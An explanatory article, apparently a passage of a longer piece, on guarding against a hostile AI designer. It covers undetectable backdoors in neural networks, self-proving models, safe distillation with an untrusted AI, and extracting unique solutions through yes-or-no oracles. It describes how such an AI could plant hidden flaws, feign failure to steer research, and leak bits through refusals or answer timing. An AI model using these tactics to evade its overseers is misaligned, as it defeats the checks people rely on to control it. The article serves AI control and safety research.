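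The theorem rules out only efficient tests that people run without help, so they could still require the designer to prove that the flaw is absent, and then check the proof. An honest designer might be able to produce a valid proof, which a dishonest one couldn't, but nobody knows whether such proofs would be short enough to check.

A simpler precaution is for people to take only a training recipe from the designer and train the network themselves. They would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, because control over those can be enough to plant a flaw. Neither step helps if the designer has hidden something in the recipe. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that extra training on a delivered network may leave a flaw intact, and that adding noise to the inputs is reliable only if people know how large an input change triggers the flaw. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not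 Cryptographic* (2026) cites work from 2025 on removing flaws without detecting them first.

#### Do the assumptions still hold?

One of the assumptions is that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a fast quantum algorithm that AI had discovered for lattices with extra algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two problems on which much new cryptography relies can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. But the undetectable flaws rely on lattices without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack on such lattices and that some of its results strengthen the case for their security.

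The result for arbitrary models needs only that some secure method of signing digital messages exists. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that AI significantly weakened one candidate, HAWK, but there are many others. All the assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes speculation about unpublished breakthroughs, but there is no public solution to the P versus NP problem. Even if an assumption were false, people would still have to find the test that exposes the flaw.

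### Models that prove each answer

If people can't rule out a flaw in the network, they can check its answers one at a time. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove to a verifier, a short program written by people, that each of its answers is correct.

Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, it could add that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier confirms the arithmetic and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

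For harder questions, the model and the verifier can exchange several messages. This is called an interactive proof. The verifier asks questions that depend on random choices, so a model that defends a wrong answer will very probably get caught. The guarantee has two parts:

- Soundness: for every input, and against every model, however powerful, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.
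- Verifiability: on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β.

Together they imply that the model is right at least β − s of the time, or at least 95% if β is 96% and s is 1%. More importantly, a user can rely on an individual answer once the verifier has accepted it, while an ordinary accuracy score applies only on average.

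A model can learn this from records of successful exchanges, or by trial and error, with a reward whenever the verifier accepts. In an experiment on greatest common divisors, a small transformer trained on annotated records reached a β of 96%, according to a summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

This method works well when the designer is untrusted, because soundness doesn't depend on who trained the model. A hidden flaw can make the model fail to prove an answer, but it can't make the verifier accept a wrong one more often than s allows. But the method needs an exact definition of a right answer, which "do not harm humans" doesn't supply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a human verifier.

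### Copying a trusted judge with untrusted help

Sometimes nobody can define the right answers, but a trusted source, such as a panel of experts, can give them one at a time. The panel is too slow for everyday use, so people ask a powerful AI to build a fast copy of it. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* asks how they can avoid disaster if the copy is wrong about one crucial question.

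The problem takes the form of a game. The trusted source, g, and the AI's copy of it, f, both answer yes or no to every input. A crucial input, x*, is picked at random, and people don't know which it is. Before they release f, they can read its code, question g and talk to the AI. After the release they can no longer consult g. For each new input, they must decide, with a little help from the AI, whether to use f's answer or flag the input as unsafe.

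To win, people must flag the input x* if f is wrong there. If f is a perfect copy and the AI has been honest throughout, they must flag at most a small share of inputs, since otherwise they could win by flagging everything. People have a realistic amount of computing time, while the AI has unlimited time.

#### Sampling

People begin by querying g on a large random sample of inputs. Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe g, so there are 2^1000 candidate functions. With a sample of 700,000 inputs, a candidate that disagrees with g on more than one input in a thousand has less than an e^-700 chance of matching every answer. Even with 2^1000 candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate matches every answer is below one in a thousand. The candidates that do match therefore almost certainly all agree with g on at least 99.9% of inputs.

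So on a random input, an average of at most 0.1% of the survivors are wrong. At most 1% of inputs can have more than 10% of the survivors wrong, since otherwise the average would be higher. Because x* is random, there is about a 99% chance that at least 90% of the survivors are right about it. In that case, if f is wrong about x*, at most 10% of the survivors agree with f.

People can therefore judge f's answer to any input by the share of survivors that agree with it. They use the answer if the share is large and flag the input if the share is small. But there may be too many survivors to list, so the AI has to count them and prove its count is right.

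#### Proving the size of a set

Before the release, the AI states how many survivors there are and gives an interactive proof that the count is correct. Such proofs exist for anything a computer can work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the survivors qualifies because a computer can check the candidates one by one and keep a running total.

After the release, people use a quicker method that shows only that a set is large. Suppose 1,000 candidates survive and the AI says 900 of them agree with f on the new input. People choose a random rule that assigns every candidate to one of 2,000 boxes, then choose a box at random. They ask the AI for a survivor in that box that agrees with f.

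If 900 survivors agree with f, the chosen box contains at least one of them about 36% of the time. If only 100 do, the figure is at most 5%. Over 200 rounds, an honest AI would succeed about 72 times, and a dishonest one would succeed at most ten times on average. The AI can't fake a success, because people run each candidate it submits and check that it matches the sample, agrees with f and belongs in the box.

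If the AI refuses to answer or fails a check, people flag the input. An uncooperative AI can make the system useless, but it can't get a wrong answer to x* accepted by refusing or failing checks. The theorem is that people can win the game with high probability for any family of functions that have reasonably short descriptions and run reasonably fast.

#### Why nobody can use it yet

The proof relies on x* being random. In the example, the survivors may disagree widely on up to 1% of inputs, and a hostile AI that could choose x* would put the flaw there. In draft notes on a very similar game, awestover calls the random placement "a bit strange", but suggests it would fit a case where one AI tells another to misbehave on a signal picked at random, so that people couldn't guess it.

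The AI would also have to go through 2^1000 candidates, which would take longer than the age of the universe on any conceivable computer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks to interactive proofs in which an honest prover needs only a realistic amount of time. These would reduce the work needed to prove the result of a feasible computation, but counting all the survivors isn't feasible.

People would need the AI's help for as long as they used f. They could send it all their random choices in advance, so that it would only have to read each input and reply with a proof. But the untrusted AI would still have considerable leverage, because the system would stop working whenever the AI stopped cooperating.

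The number of questions for g grows with the length of g's description. If describing g took a billion 16-bit weights, the same calculation would require about 11 trillion answers from the panel. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* expresses the hope that "act acceptably" has a much simpler description than everything people value, which is plausible but unproven. The paper also covers only one crucial input, though it suggests that extending the result to several might be easy.

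### Leaving the designer no choice

Another way to contain a hostile designer is to limit how much it can communicate. Arbital's theorem oracle is the strictest version of this, because only one bit, the checker's yes or no, leaves the sealed computer. If the answer is yes, people learn only something that was already true when they asked.

However, people learn very little this way. For example, they might learn that a pump controller meeting their specification exists, but not get the controller itself. If they let the AI provide one, it can pick any controller that meets the specification, and it may pick the most harmful.

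One remedy, which Ammann also proposes, is to demand a provably unique solution. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests doing this by asking for the shortest solution that meets the specification and, if several are equally short, the first alphabetically.

People can extract the controller through yes-or-no questions. They might ask whether one exists that is shorter than 1,000 bits, then 500, and so on until they know the exact length of the shortest one. Then they ask whether one of that length begins with 0, and find the remaining bits in the same way. The AI can prove a yes by showing a suitable controller to the checker, which then discards it. Proving a no is harder because the AI has to show that no such controller exists, which may require an interactive proof.

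The AI can still refuse to answer. If a design is a million bits long, people need about a million questions. If they give up at the first refusal, the AI can choose only where to stop, which conveys about 20 bits. If they ask different questions instead, each refusal can convey another bit. An AI could also steer a research programme by solving the problems that lead towards a plan it likes and pretending to fail at the others. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests deciding in advance which questions to ask after each possible answer, and comparing several AIs. The time an answer takes can also carry a message, so people should wait for a fixed period before looking at the result.

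Uniqueness also means that people have to specify what makes a controller good, as well as what makes it safe. The shortest controller that keeps every dose between 0 and 10 milligrams is probably one that always gives the same dose, perhaps zero. That controller would be useless, and in another setting the shortest solution could be dangerous by accident. In the original plan, people specify only safety, which works only if the designer can choose among safe designs and tries to choose a good one.
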